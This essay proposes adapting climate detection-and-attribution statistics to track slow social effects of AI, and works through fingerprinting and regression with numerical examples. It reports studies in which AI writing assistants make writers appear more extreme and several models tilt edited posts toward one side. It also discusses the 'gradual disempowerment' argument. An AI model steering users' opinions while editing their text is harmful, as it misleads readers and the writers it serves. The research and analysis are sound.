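# Detecting and Attributing Slow Societal Effects of AI: What Climate Science Offers

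## Slow social change and the problem of tracing its cause

Climate scientists use detection and attribution to test whether the climate has changed by more than its ordinary fluctuations would produce and, if it has, to estimate how much each possible cause contributed. They developed these methods because human influence on temperature arrived in small increments, while weather varies far more from one year to the next, so the influence could not be detected from any single hot day. Artificial intelligence (AI) may similarly be changing what people believe, what they can do unaided and how institutions work, through many small effects that never amount to an incident. To find out, researchers would have to detect a slow change in a noisy record and then separate AI's contribution from that of everything else happening at the time.

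### A small effect on many writers

People now send AI systems tens of billions of requests a month for help with writing. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured how that help affects the way writers come across. In the main experiment, 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom wrote paragraphs with their opinions on political propositions. One of three AI models then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their view. The researchers had about 10,000 other people rate both versions, without telling them anything about AI.

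Readers rated writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the writers used AI. Confidence ratings for the unassisted paragraphs had a standard deviation (typical spread around the average) of 24.1 points, about three times the effect, so a reader could not tell from one confident paragraph whether its writer had used AI. Writers edited the AI's version only 23% of the time. In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs nonetheless shifted readers' own opinions 1.41 points further than unassisted ones did.

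The evidence so far suggests that these nudges mostly point the same way, so they may not cancel out across a population. The three models in the experiment never pushed significantly in opposite directions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for nine language models that were asked to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. Models from different companies tended to tilt a given topic in the same direction, and one model pulled posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism.

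Tsirtsis and colleagues then worked out what a constant tilt would do in a network of people who read one another's edited posts. In the simplest case everybody starts with the same opinion and is equally stubborn, and opinion at each step follows the rule

x(t+1) = λ·x(0) + (1 − λ)·[m·x(t) + (1 − m)·ν]

Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The weight that people keep on their starting opinion x(0) is λ. The square bracket is what they see of other people's opinions once the AI has edited them: ν is the opinion the AI treats as neutral, and 1 − m is the strength of its pull. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) gives the point where opinion comes to rest:

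x* = [λ·x(0) + (1 − λ)(1 − m)·ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)·m]

With a starting opinion of 0.50, a neutral point of 0.70, m = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, one edit moves a post from 0.50 to 0.52. The population's opinion settles at about 0.56, a shift nearly three times as large. If people are more stubborn (λ = 0.6), it settles at about 0.51, so the network dampens the edit's effect. The model shows that amplification is possible under conditions that may or may not hold, but it is not evidence that opinion has actually moved.

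### Detecting a change and naming its cause

The death penalty is a useful case for considering what the record would look like if AI writing tools were moving public opinion. It was among the topics in the drafting test, and the polling company Gallup has asked Americans about it since 1936. Support has ranged from 42% in 1966 to 80% in 1994, according to *New poll says death penalty support lowest in 45 years*, by the campaign group Death Penalty Focus. In October 2026 it was 49%, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion* page.

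The polls taken before AI writing tools came into wide use are the baseline, the measurements made before the suspected cause began to act. Opinion changed a good deal over the course of these polls. Some of this change is internal variability, the fluctuations a system shows with no outside influence. In the climate, the standard example is El Niño, a recurrent release of heat from the Pacific Ocean that makes some years warmer than others. Other change comes from forcings, which are outside influences on the system. Forcings can be human-made, like greenhouse gas emissions, or natural, like volcanic eruptions. AI would be one of several forcings on opinion about the death penalty. An analyst has to decide what counts as outside a society, which is less obvious than what counts as outside the atmosphere.

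The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the expected change divided by the typical size of internal variability. The writing experiment is a rough analogue, with the variation in readers' judgements as the noise. For a single rating, the ratio is 7.8 divided by 24.1, or about 0.3. Averaging reduces this noise, and with some 70 independent ratings of each kind of paragraph, the gap would be twice its sampling error. This is why an experiment with thousands of readers could detect a difference that no single reader could. Averaging more responses helps less with a national opinion series. If opinion itself drifts by several points for reasons unconnected with AI, a larger poll measures the drift more precisely but does not reduce it.

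Detection means showing that a change is larger than ordinary variability would produce, without identifying its cause. *Detection and attribution methodologies overview*, an appendix on climate methods, puts the usual threshold at less than about a 10% chance that internal variability alone would produce the change. The death penalty series fell from 80% to 49%, which is a large drop, but 49% is within the range the series covered decades before anyone wrote with AI. The fall also began in the 1990s and has averaged about one point a year since 1994, so a total AI effect of two points would look like two more years of the old trend.

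Attribution means showing how much of a detected change is due to a particular cause. The climate scientist Francis Zwiers, drawing on international guidance from 2010, stresses that this involves comparing several causes and attaching a level of statistical confidence to the result. One cause can contribute more than the total change if others offset it. The Australian ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes estimates that greenhouse gases have contributed about 1.5°C of warming and other human influences about 0.4°C of cooling, which leaves the observed warming of 1.1°C.

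Gallup's explanation for the decline in support does not involve AI. According to NewsNation's *Support for death penalty falls to lowest level in decades*, younger Americans first encountered the issue when many states had suspended or repealed capital punishment, often after courts had cleared prisoners on death row. If younger people also use AI more than their elders, heavy users of AI will show lower support even if AI has had no effect on anyone. Age is then a confounder, meaning another influence, linked to the suspected cause, that could produce the same change. Climate scientists know this problem best from studying the impacts of warming. According to ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions*, the main task in explaining changes in the climate itself is to separate human influence from internal variability, whereas the main task for impacts is often to separate warming from other outside influences.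 AI's effects on society look more like the impacts of warming than like changes in the climate itself.

A change in survey method can also look like a change in opinion. Pew Research Center (2026) found 66% support in July 2026 on its mainly online panel, and it finds more support online than by telephone. A pollster who switched from telephone to online surveys in, say, 2023 would record a jump in support just as AI tools were spreading, even if nobody had changed their mind.

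Ideally, an analyst would know the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the suspected cause. Röttger and colleagues had something close to it, because each writer had also written a paragraph alone. There is no second United States without AI for comparison. Climate scientists faced the same problem. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, acknowledged that certainty about causes would require controlled experiments on the climate system. Climate scientists instead ran their models with and without human influence and looked for the distinctive patterns, or fingerprints, that different causes leave. AI researchers have the advantage that they can run real experiments on individuals, but these fall far short of showing how AI affects a whole society over ten years.

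### Why timing matters

A slow effect takes time to rise above the noise. If AI shifted support for a policy by a fifth of a percentage point a year, and support varied by two points for other reasons, the signal would take ten years just to equal the noise. Meanwhile, people would keep building AI into their work.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston, argued that while people can still change a technology easily, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and embed it in social and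 economic life. The same process makes the technology hard to remove. For detection, this means that growing use strengthens the signal but also makes it harder to act on.

Collingridge thought there were ways to manage the dilemma. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and managing entrenchment, the state in which a change has become hard or impossible to reverse. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. Earlier detection would fit well with his remedies, since a warning is most useful while alternatives still exist.

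The loss of expertise could make AI's effects hard to reverse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals have less reason to train for a task once they expect AI to take it over, so the skill may decline before the task is automated. A generation that never learned to draft an argument unaided could not simply start doing so if AI drafting turned out to have a serious fault. They would need teachers, who might also be scarce.

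Institutions can also come to depend on AI. Röttger and colleagues note that AI-assisted text already appears in speeches to legislatures, legal arguments and peer reviews, and that some employers may be giving up on written applications as evidence of ability. Once a court or university has adapted its procedures to such text, it would have to change those procedures as well as the software to go back. Kulveit and colleagues add that the disadvantage of not using AI grows as more people adopt it, until some parts of culture may be accessible only through AI, much as most people now need a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

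When no group is left unexposed to AI, researchers also lose evidence of its effects. Comparing users with non-users works only if the non-users are unaffected, and a person who has never opened a chatbot still reads posts, news and job applications that other people wrote with one. In the network model above, everyone's opinion shifts because everyone reads edited text. Users and non-users could then look the same in a survey because the effect had reached both. A society might then find a change hard to reverse and also be unable to show that AI had caused it.

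### How much there is to fear

Kulveit and colleagues give the most far-reaching reason to worry about entrenchment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to keep those citizens educated and reasonably content. If AI takes over the work, that reason weakens, and so does people's power to demand such treatment. Where existing incentives already reward bad outcomes, AI may produce those outcomes more effectively. Problems in one system then spread to the others, as when economic power buys influence over policy. The result would be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, without any AI system having seized power. Economic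 growth might hide the shift by keeping the usual indicators healthy throughout.

This argument about incentives describes a risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Past technologies met resistance and political conflict, and people changed course when they disliked the direction of change. The objection weakens any forecast of uninterrupted decline, but it applies less to effects that nobody notices, since people can hardly organise against a change they have not seen. It also raises a complication that climate scientists did not face in the same form, because a society that learns it is changing may react and alter the trend under study.

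Heavy use of AI is not in itself a harm. The writers in the experiment preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. Readers found the AI version clearer and much more informative. Kulveit and colleagues write that a culture in which AI produces and filters most of the content is "not obviously bad in and of itself". Detecting an effect of AI on writing or jobs does not show whether the effect is harmful, and it may be an improvement.

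Writers' preferences do not settle the question either. Most of the same writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. Yet in a follow-up experiment with 669 new writers, warnings that AI had this tendency did not reliably make people edit its text more or choose it less. When the researchers adjusted the AI to exaggerate about half as much, writers preferred its text in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, because it lost some of the confidence and clarity they liked.

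### Slow harm from chemicals

Regulators have dealt with slow, low-dose harm before. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how toxicologists at DuPont, around 1961, linked low doses of the synthetic compounds now known as PFAS to enlarged livers in rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and by the time public research caught up, the compounds had spread into packaging, water supplies and human blood. Exposure raised the risk of disease across a population, but nobody could reliably say which patients would have stayed well without it. Smuha, a legal scholar, argues that AI's harm to society as a whole is distinct from its harm to individuals or groups, and that laws that apply only once a particular person has been injured may miss it. She proposes remedies drawn from environmental law, including independent public monitoring.

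American regulators had to act without certainty about low doses, and in the early 1980s different agencies were drawing very different estimates from the same studies. A 1983 National Academy of Sciences report, known as the Red Book, brought some order by separating the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of what to do about it. It also called for estimates of exposure and of the relation between dose and response, both of which would be useful to know for AI. The comparison is limited because a chemical stays the same compound from year to year, whereas developers change AI models constantly, and because restricting a system that produces text raises questions of free expression that restricting a solvent does not.

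Toxicologists could also give measured doses to rats. Climate scientists could not run such experiments on the atmosphere, just as no one can on a whole society, so they had to work from one uncontrolled history. According to the ARC Centre, tracing a change to its cause this way usually requires good observations over enough time and space, an understanding of the processes at work, and models that reproduce them. Climate scientists had thermometers and the physics of heat, while researchers studying AI have surveys, job records and large quantities of text, but much weaker theories of how people and institutions respond. Can methods built for the climate trace social changes to AI before those changes are hard to reverse?

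## 1979 to 1996: Finding a human pattern in natural climate variability

In 1979 the physicist Klaus Hasselmann, founding director of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, published a paper on how to tell a real response of the atmosphere from its ordinary fluctuations. Researchers had already seen by the early 1970s that they needed to separate signal from noise when judging experiments with global atmospheric models, according to *From Decoding Turbulence to Unveiling the Fingerprint of Climate Change* (von Storch, 2022), a book about Hasselmann by a former colleague. Hasselmann's paper offered a general method, but readers found it difficult, and he explained it far more clearly in *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change* (1993).

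Detecting a human pattern is difficult partly because there is only one Earth, and its recorded history is short compared with the number of measurements in it. Dividing a world map into cells of five degrees of latitude and longitude gives 2,592 cells, but 90 years of records contain only three separate 30-year trends.

In a 1979 paper quoted in Sippel's (2022) lecture slides *Trend Attribution 2*, Hasselmann rejected "individual gridpoint statistics" and treated the whole map as a single object with many dimensions. If each cell were tested on its own at the usual 5% error rate, about 130 of the 2,592 cells would show a "significant" change by chance. Because weather systems cover many cells at once, these false alarms would tend to form clusters and look like regional changes.

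### The 1979 test

Hammerling, Katzfuss and Smith, in *Climate Change Detection and Attribution*, lay out the original test. The analyst writes the observed changes at n locations as a list of numbers, the vector Φ. Natural variability adds noise to each of them, which the analyst assumes to follow a bell curve around zero. The covariance matrix C is a table that records how much each measurement fluctuates and how far each pair of measurements fluctuates together. The analyst estimates C from data, treats it as known, and calculates

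X² = Φᵀ C⁻¹ Φ

If the measurements are independent, X² is the sum, over all locations, of the squared ratio of the change to its noise. Under the null hypothesis of no signal, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. The analyst claims detection if X² exceeds the 95th percentile of that distribution.

With one measurement, that threshold is 3.84. With 100 it is about 124, because noise alone adds about 1 to X² for each location, for a total of around 100, give or take 14. Suppose the climate has changed along one pattern by three times the noise in that pattern. The change adds about 9 to X². An analyst who knew the pattern and tested only for it would detect the change about 85% of the time, while one who didn't know it and tested all 100 dimensions of the same data would succeed only about 16% of the time. Hasselmann compares the second analyst's task to finding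 a "needle in a haystack", and adding thermometers can make it harder.

His remedy was to predict the pattern beforehand. In the 1979 version, the analyst assumes that the signal is a combination of a few known patterns and tests only how strongly those patterns appear. The predictions come from physics, usually by way of a climate model. In the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2021*, Bjorn Stevens, a later director of Hasselmann's institute, compares this with the search for gravitational waves, which physicists could pick out of overwhelming noise only because they had calculated what the signal should look like. The prediction has to come first because an analyst who looks through the data for a striking pattern and then tests that same pattern is still searching all the dimensions, but with a threshold meant for one.

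### Giving more weight to quieter measurements

Many researchers were looking for the single most sensitive index of climate change, such as sea ice extent, sea level or global mean temperature. Hasselmann thought that every variable might carry some of the signal and that the best index would be a weighted sum of all of them. If g is the predicted signal and f is the list of weights, the signal-to-noise ratio of the sum is

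R = fᵀg / √(fᵀCf)

The intuitive choice is to use the predicted signal itself as the weights (f = g), so that places where the model predicts a large change count for more. Hasselmann showed that this is generally not the best choice. The weights that make R as large as possible are

f = C⁻¹g

When the measurements are independent, each measurement's weight is its expected signal divided by the variance of its noise (the standard deviation squared).

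Take two independent indicators. The first has an expected signal of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 2. The second has a smaller expected signal, 1, but its noise is only 0.5. With the raw signal as weights, 2 and 1, the calculation is:

- Signal: 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5
- Noise: √(2² × 2² + 1² × 0.5²) = √16.25 ≈ 4.03
- Ratio: 5 / 4.03 ≈ 1.24

The optimal weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.25 = 4:

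- Signal: 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 5
- Noise: √(0.5² × 2² + 4² × 0.5²) = √5 ≈ 2.24
- Ratio: 5 / 2.24 ≈ 2.24

A ratio of about 2 is enough for detection at the 5% level, so the expected signal would be detectable with the second set of weights but not with the first. The second indicator alone has a ratio of 2, so using it alone would work better than combining both indicators with the raw weights.

A noisy indicator can still be useful if its noise is correlated with the noise in another indicator. If the noise in these two indicators had a correlation of 0.9, the best weight for the first one would be negative and the ratio would rise to 2.7. The analyst would then be using the first indicator mainly to measure the shared noise and subtract it from the second. Analysts can do the same with noise from an El Niño, because it disturbs temperatures in many places at once.

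The weighting applies to dates as well as places. The usual way to detect a steady trend is to fit a regression line, which is the best method if each year's noise is unrelated to the next year's. But the climate also has slow swings, and these shift the best weights towards the two ends of the record. In the extreme case, where each year starts from where the last one finished, only the difference between the start and end of the record helps to detect the trend. In one set of Hasselmann's examples, optimal weighting raised the square of the signal-to-noise ratio by 4% to 250%, with the largest gains where slow fluctuations were strongest.

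It is debatable whether a detection of this kind establishes the whole predicted pattern or only a change in its low-noise part. In the two-indicator example, four-fifths of the squared signal-to-noise ratio comes from the second, less noisy indicator. Hasselmann took the cautious view in 1979, when he equated the estimated signal with the weighted, low-noise pattern. By 1993 he preferred to say that a theory predicts the complete pattern, so evidence for any part of it counts as evidence for the whole, though he admitted that one could argue for either view. The statistical significance is the same under both, but the second relies more on the model that supplied the prediction.

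### Estimating the noise from control runs

All of this depends on C, which is hard to estimate from observations alone. The instrumental record is too short to show how 30-year trends vary, and it may already contain the human influence being tested for. Climate scientists therefore use control runs, in which a climate model simulates centuries with greenhouse gases, solar output and volcanic activity held fixed. Any trends then come from the model's own chaotic weather and ocean currents.

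Even a long control run is too short to estimate C well. For a map of 2,592 cells, C has about 3.4 million distinct entries. Hammerling and colleagues put the best case at around 2,000 years of simulation, which would give 66 separate 30-year trends. With so few examples, many patterns never occur in the sample and so seem to have no noise. The estimated matrix then has no inverse, and patterns that seem to have almost no noise would receive enormous weights because the sample is too small.

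Analysts avoid this problem by keeping only a few principal components, which climate scientists call empirical orthogonal functions. The first is the pattern that accounts for the most variability, and each later one accounts for the most of what remains while being uncorrelated with the others. Hasselmann expected that 5 to 20 might be enough. Optimal weighting favours patterns with little natural variability, but those with the least are the hardest to estimate accurately from a short simulation. Analysts therefore have to discard them and look for the less variable patterns among the highly variable ones they keep.

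They also need a second, independent stretch of simulation to test the result. The weights favour patterns that happened to vary little in the first stretch, so an estimate of the noise from that stretch will be too low.

A poor noise estimate can make the optimal weights perform worse than the raw ones. Suppose the second indicator in the example has a noise level of 1.5, but the control run gives 0.5. The analyst would still use weights of 0.5 and 4 and believe the ratio is 2.24. The actual ratio would be 0.82, lower than the 1.17 from the raw weights. With no signal present, a test using the optimal weights would report a detection about 47% of the time instead of 5%. Hegerl (1997) compared Hasselmann's method with similar ones by two other researchers and concluded that optimal methods beat conventional ones only if the estimate of variability is reliable enough.

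Perhaps for this reason, opinions differ on how much the optimisation has mattered in practice. Von Storch calls it elegant but says researchers hardly ever used it. Sippel's slides describe optimal fingerprinting as the state of the art. There is better evidence for the simpler idea of using a pattern at all. Sippel cites an analysis of many runs of one climate model in which the signal-to-noise ratio was three times as high for global mean temperature as for any single grid point, and about ten times as high for the best pattern.

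### Surface temperature

In *Detecting greenhouse-gas-induced climate change with an optimal fingerprint method*, Hegerl, von Storch and colleagues (1996) applied the full procedure to surface warming, using maps of near-surface temperature trends over periods of 15 to 30 years. Their fingerprint was the pattern of warming simulated by a coupled model, which joins the atmosphere to the ocean. They reduced this pattern to a small number of dimensions, gave more weight to those with less natural variability, and projected the observations onto the result. This produced a single number for each period, which they could compare with the numbers expected from natural variability alone.

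Hegerl and colleagues estimated natural variability in two ways. They used long control runs from several models, which include variability from within the climate system, but only as the models simulate it. They also used the observations themselves, after subtracting an estimate of greenhouse warming. What remained included the effects of volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, and it depended on an assumption about the greenhouse warming they were trying to detect. They called the combined estimate the best they could offer and said that its uncertainties were large.

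The most recent 20-year and 30-year trends, ending in 1994, were larger than this variability would explain. The researchers rejected the null hypothesis with a risk of error below 2.5% to 5%. The 5% figure came from one control run with a single extreme event that they considered questionable. They also described these percentages as the probability that natural variability had caused the warming, but such a test gives the chance of a trend this large if natural variability, as they had estimated it, were the only cause.

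Optimal weighting increased the signal-to-noise ratio by only 10% to 30% in most cases. The detailed geography also contributed little. The global average dominated the predicted signal, and once the researchers removed it, the remaining pattern resembled the observations, but not very closely. A rise in the global average is weak evidence for any particular cause, because many causes of warming would produce one. Hegerl and colleagues therefore claimed to have detected warming from some outside influence. They wrote that scientists would need to know more about how the climate responds to the sun, volcanoes and sulphate aerosols (small reflective particles that come largely from burning coal and oil) to attribute the warming specifically to greenhouse gases.

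Doubt about natural variability lessened over the next few years. In 2001 the IPCC reported that the conclusion did not depend on which model was used to estimate this variability, and that internal variability could not account for the recent changes even if it were twice as large as the models simulated. Doubling is a demanding test because it halves every signal-to-noise ratio. The IPCC still considered estimates of variability over longer periods uncertain, and it warned that comparing the models with observations had limited power to reveal an error.

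### Warming below and cooling above

A brighter sun and more greenhouse gases would both warm the surface, but their effects differ higher up. Greenhouse gases warm the troposphere, the lowest 10 to 15 kilometres of the atmosphere, by absorbing heat that rises from the ground. In the stratosphere above it, extra carbon dioxide mainly helps the thin air radiate heat to space, so the air cools. A brighter sun would warm both layers, partly because ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light.

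A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that greenhouse gases change the temperatures of the lower and upper layers by +1 and −1, while a brighter sun changes them by +1 and +1. An analyst who measures only the lower layer sees +1 in both cases. One who subtracts the upper layer from the lower gets 2 for greenhouse gases and 0 for the sun. That difference stays at 0 however much the sun warms the lower layer. The real patterns are less tidy, but they differ in the same way.

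In *A Search for Human Influences on the Thermal Structure of the Atmosphere* (1995; final version 1996), Santer, Taylor and colleagues looked for this pattern in temperatures measured at different heights between 1963 and 1987. They compared the observations with simulations that included various combinations of carbon dioxide, sulphate aerosols and stratospheric ozone loss. They used two climate models to see how much the results depended on the choice of model, and estimated natural variability from control runs.

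The test was simpler than Hasselmann's optimal one. The researchers measured how closely the observed pattern resembled the predicted one at each point in the record, then checked whether the resemblance was growing. Natural variability can produce a resemblance for a few years, but that resemblance should come and go, whereas a steadily strengthening human influence should make it grow over time. The resemblance did grow between 1963 and 1987. Santer and colleagues judged it likely that human activities were partly responsible, but added that "many uncertainties remain, particularly relating to estimates of natural variability".

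They were right to refer to human activities in general, because a cooler stratosphere does not by itself point to carbon dioxide. Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere, and industrial chemicals were the main cause of that loss. Particles from a large volcanic eruption warm the stratosphere and cool the surface for a year or two, which is roughly the reverse of the greenhouse pattern. As the particles clear, the stratosphere cools again and the surface warms, so the recovery can briefly look like the effect of greenhouse gases.

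The vertical evidence was therefore better than surface warming at ruling out the sun, but 25 years was a short record for excluding other causes. In *Human and natural influences on the changing thermal structure of the atmosphere*, Santer, Painter and colleagues (2013) used satellite measurements to show that current models were highly unlikely to produce the observed pattern through internal variability alone, or in response to the sun and volcanoes. They detected a human influence in every case, even when they allowed for much larger solar and volcanic fluctuations than any since 1979.

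To tell several causes apart, scientists need a separate fingerprint for each. Santer and Wigley (2007) describe how one group obtained these by running the same model with each of five forcings alone and then with all five together. Each simulation also contains the model's own internal variability, so the group ran every case four times and averaged the results, which halves that noise. Hasselmann had pointed out in 1993 that, because of this variability, the detection problem arises even before anyone looks at observations, but he set the difficulty aside to develop the method.

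A fingerprint can rule out only the alternative causes that researchers have thought of. Hasselmann wrote in 1997, in another passage that Sippel quotes, that attribution can test only whether the data are consistent with a finite set of candidate causes, and that some overlooked mechanism might produce the same change. The 1996 studies, which soon became the subject of public disputes, compared the observations with only a few candidates. They also did not establish how much of the warming each candidate had caused. Later researchers estimated this by fitting a scaling factor to each fingerprint.

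## 1999 to 2022: Separating several causes by regression

A climate model can predict the right pattern of change but get its size wrong. If it overestimates the cooling from sulphate aerosols, for example, an analyst who trusts that figure will also attribute too much warming to greenhouse gases. In *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting* (1999), the climate scientists Myles Allen and Simon Tett used the observations to estimate the size of each effect. They treated Hasselmann's method as a form of multiple regression, a standard way of estimating several influences at once.

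### One scaling factor for each cause

In the notation of the IPCC's *Methods Used to Detect Externally Forced Signals* (2007), the regression model is

y = Xa + u

- y is the list of observations, such as temperature trends at different places and heights.
- X is a table with one column for each cause. Each column is a fingerprint, usually the average of several climate model runs with only that cause at work.
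- a is the list of scaling factors, the numbers by which the fingerprints must be multiplied to match the observations.
- u is the internal variability in the observations. It averages zero, and analysts estimate its covariance matrix, C, from control runs.

A scaling factor of 1 means the real response is as large as the climate model predicted, 0.5 means half as large, and 0 means there is no response.

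The equation adds the effects together. *Improving Optimal Fingerprinting Methods Requires a Viewpoint beyond Statistical Science*, a 2024 article, examines the assumptions behind this: the climate responds in proportion to each cause, the causes do not interact, and internal variability stays the same as the climate changes. Allen and Tett suggested a check for interaction. The analyst runs the climate model with two causes together, subtracts the response to each alone, and treats the remainder as an extra fingerprint. If its scaling factor is clearly different from 0, adding the effects is not good enough.

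The generalised least squares estimate of the scaling factors, written â, is

â = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹ XᵀC⁻¹y

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Multiplying the observations by C⁻¹ gives more weight to the less noisy ones, as Hasselmann's optimal weights do. Multiplying by Xᵀ measures how strongly each fingerprint appears in the weighted observations. Multiplying by (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹ then adjusts for the size of the fingerprints and any overlap between them. If C is correct, the diagonal of this last matrix contains the variance of each estimate, whose square root is the standard error. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate will include the true value 95% of the time.

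Analysts claim detection if the interval for a scaling factor excludes 0. If the interval also includes 1, the observations agree with the predicted size of the effect as well as its pattern. This supports attribution if X also includes the rival causes. The IPCC asks for at least one fingerprint for human influence and one for natural influence, and analysts may use separate ones for greenhouse gases, sulphate aerosols, the sun and volcanoes.

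A very wide interval that includes 1 is weak support. An interval from 0.1 to 6 would satisfy the rule, although the real effect could be a tenth of the predicted size or six times it. An interval from 1.2 to 1.8 would be a clear detection, but it would mean that either the climate model has underestimated the response or X is missing a cause with a similar pattern.

Allen and Tett tried the method on weather-balloon records of temperature at different heights, the kind of data in which Santer and colleagues had found warming at lower heights and cooling higher up. They detected the influence of greenhouse gases with high confidence, but the combined influence of sulphate aerosols and ozone loss was less clear. A scaling factor can also be used to correct the climate model's forecasts, and Allen and Tett used theirs to estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth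 by 1.2°C to 3.4°C. A simple correlation between the predicted and observed patterns could not have given them this range, because it does not measure the size of the changes.

### Two causes and three indicators

Suppose an analyst has three indicators, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. Cause A should raise the first two indicators by 1 and leave the third unchanged, so its fingerprint is (1, 1, 0). Cause B should raise the first and third by 1 and leave the second unchanged, so its fingerprint is (1, 0, 1). The observed changes are 1.9, 1.1 and 0.9.

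Because the noise is equal and independent, the formula reduces to two ordinary equations:

- 2a₁ + a₂ = 1.9 + 1.1 = 3.0
- a₁ + 2a₂ = 1.9 + 0.9 = 2.8

The solution is 1.07 for A and 0.87 for B. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/3), or 0.16, so the intervals, two standard errors either side, are 0.75 to 1.39 for A and 0.55 to 1.19 for B. Both exclude 0 and include 1, so the analyst can attribute the changes to both causes, provided that no third cause contributed. The first indicator, which rose by almost 2, could not separate the two causes on its own, but only A affects the second indicator and only B affects the third.

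If the analyst had not thought of B and fitted A alone, A's scaling factor would be 1.5, plus or minus 0.28. This estimate would include part of B's effect, even though it looks like a confident detection of A. *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond*, a 2023 review, warns of misattribution for this reason. The review derives a very similar equation from the physics of how systems respond to small forcings.

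### Causes with similar patterns

If B's fingerprint were instead (1, 0.9, 0.1), which closely resembles A's, the standard error of A's scaling factor would rise from 0.16 to about 1.56. The standard error depends only on the fingerprints and the noise, not on the observations.

If both causes act as predicted and the noise is the same as before, the observations will be 1.9, 2.0 and 0.0. The estimate for A is then 2.27, with an interval from −0.8 to 5.3, and the estimate for B is −0.33, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.9. Both intervals include zero, so the analyst can detect neither cause, even though both are acting as predicted.

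The two scaling factors still add up to 1.93, plus or minus 0.32. The analyst therefore knows the total quite accurately but has almost no idea how to divide it between A and B, since raising one factor and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes the fit. Treating A and B as a single cause, with the combined fingerprint (2, 1.9, 0.1), gives a scaling factor of 1.00, plus or minus 0.14. The analyst could reasonably report that A and B together explain the change, which is often the most that can be concluded.

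Getting the standard error back to 0.16 by collecting more of the same data would take 91 independent sets of the three measurements, and there is only one Earth to measure. A fourth indicator that A raises by 1 and B lowers by 1 would help much more. With the same noise as the others, it alone would reduce the standard error to 0.12. The temperature of the upper atmosphere is such an indicator for greenhouse gases and the sun, because they change it in opposite directions. Two social changes that reach the same people at the same time would be just as hard to separate, and a larger survey would help much less than a measure on which their effects differ.

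### Checking the noise estimate

All these intervals depend on C, and climate models tend to simulate too little variability at small scales. The analyst must also choose how many patterns of variability to keep. Allen and Tett pointed out that the intervals nearly always get narrower as that number rises, even if there is no signal, because the control run has too little noise in the added patterns.

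Their residual consistency test gives a stopping point. The analyst subtracts the fitted effects from the observations and checks whether what remains looks like the noise in the control run:

r² = (y − Xâ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − Xâ)

If the simulated noise is right, r² follows a chi-squared distribution with κ − m degrees of freedom, where κ is the number of patterns or indicators and m is the number of causes. Too high a value suggests that the control run has too little noise. The analyst increases κ until the test fails and claims detection only from results at smaller values of κ.

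In the first example, with two distinct causes, the residuals are all about 0.03 in size and r² is 0.08, far below the 5% threshold of 3.84. If the control run had given a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the intervals would have shrunk to plus or minus 0.03. Both would have excluded 1, and the analyst would have mistakenly concluded that the predicted effects were the wrong size. But r² would have been 8.3, high enough to show that the noise estimate was wrong.

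The test can also reveal a missing cause, but only if that cause's pattern differs enough from those of the causes included. When the analyst leaves B out of the first example, r² is 28, well above the threshold of 5.99. When B's fingerprint is instead (1, 0.9, 0.1), leaving it out gives A a scaling factor of 1.95, plus or minus 0.28. The regression then attributes nearly all of B's effect to A, and the test misses the omission because r² is only 0.13.

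Allen and Tett acknowledged that if the control run lacks a form of natural variability with the same pattern as the human fingerprint, the regression will attribute that variability to human influence and leave nothing unusual in the residuals. They also warned that passing the test does not show that the uncertainty estimates are correct, since the test may be too weak to detect an error in them.

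The margins of error for the scaling factors come from the second, independent stretch of control run. The analyst applies the finished weights to segments of it, as if each were a set of observations. Nothing forces the climate in a control run, so the true scaling factors are 0, and the spread of the estimates around 0 shows how uncertain they are.

A short second sample limits how much confidence anyone can claim. With the equivalent of 15 independent segments, the interval in the first example would widen from ±0.32 to ±0.35. Allen and Tett calculated that such a sample could support a claim at about the 5% level at best. Claiming a one-in-a-thousand result would mean guessing at extremes that the control run had never produced. They preferred to report that the control run had stayed within a given range for, say, 300 years. Using a different climate model for the second sample is safer,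 but models often share components and may share errors.

### Noise in the fingerprints

The regression so far has treated X as exact, but a fingerprint from a climate model still contains some of the model's simulated weather after the analyst averages several runs. This noise biases the scaling factors, usually towards 0, because random errors in a fingerprint make it match the observations less well. In a regression with one cause, if the true fingerprint's variance across places is four times that of its noise, a true scaling factor of 1 will be estimated as about 0.8 on average.

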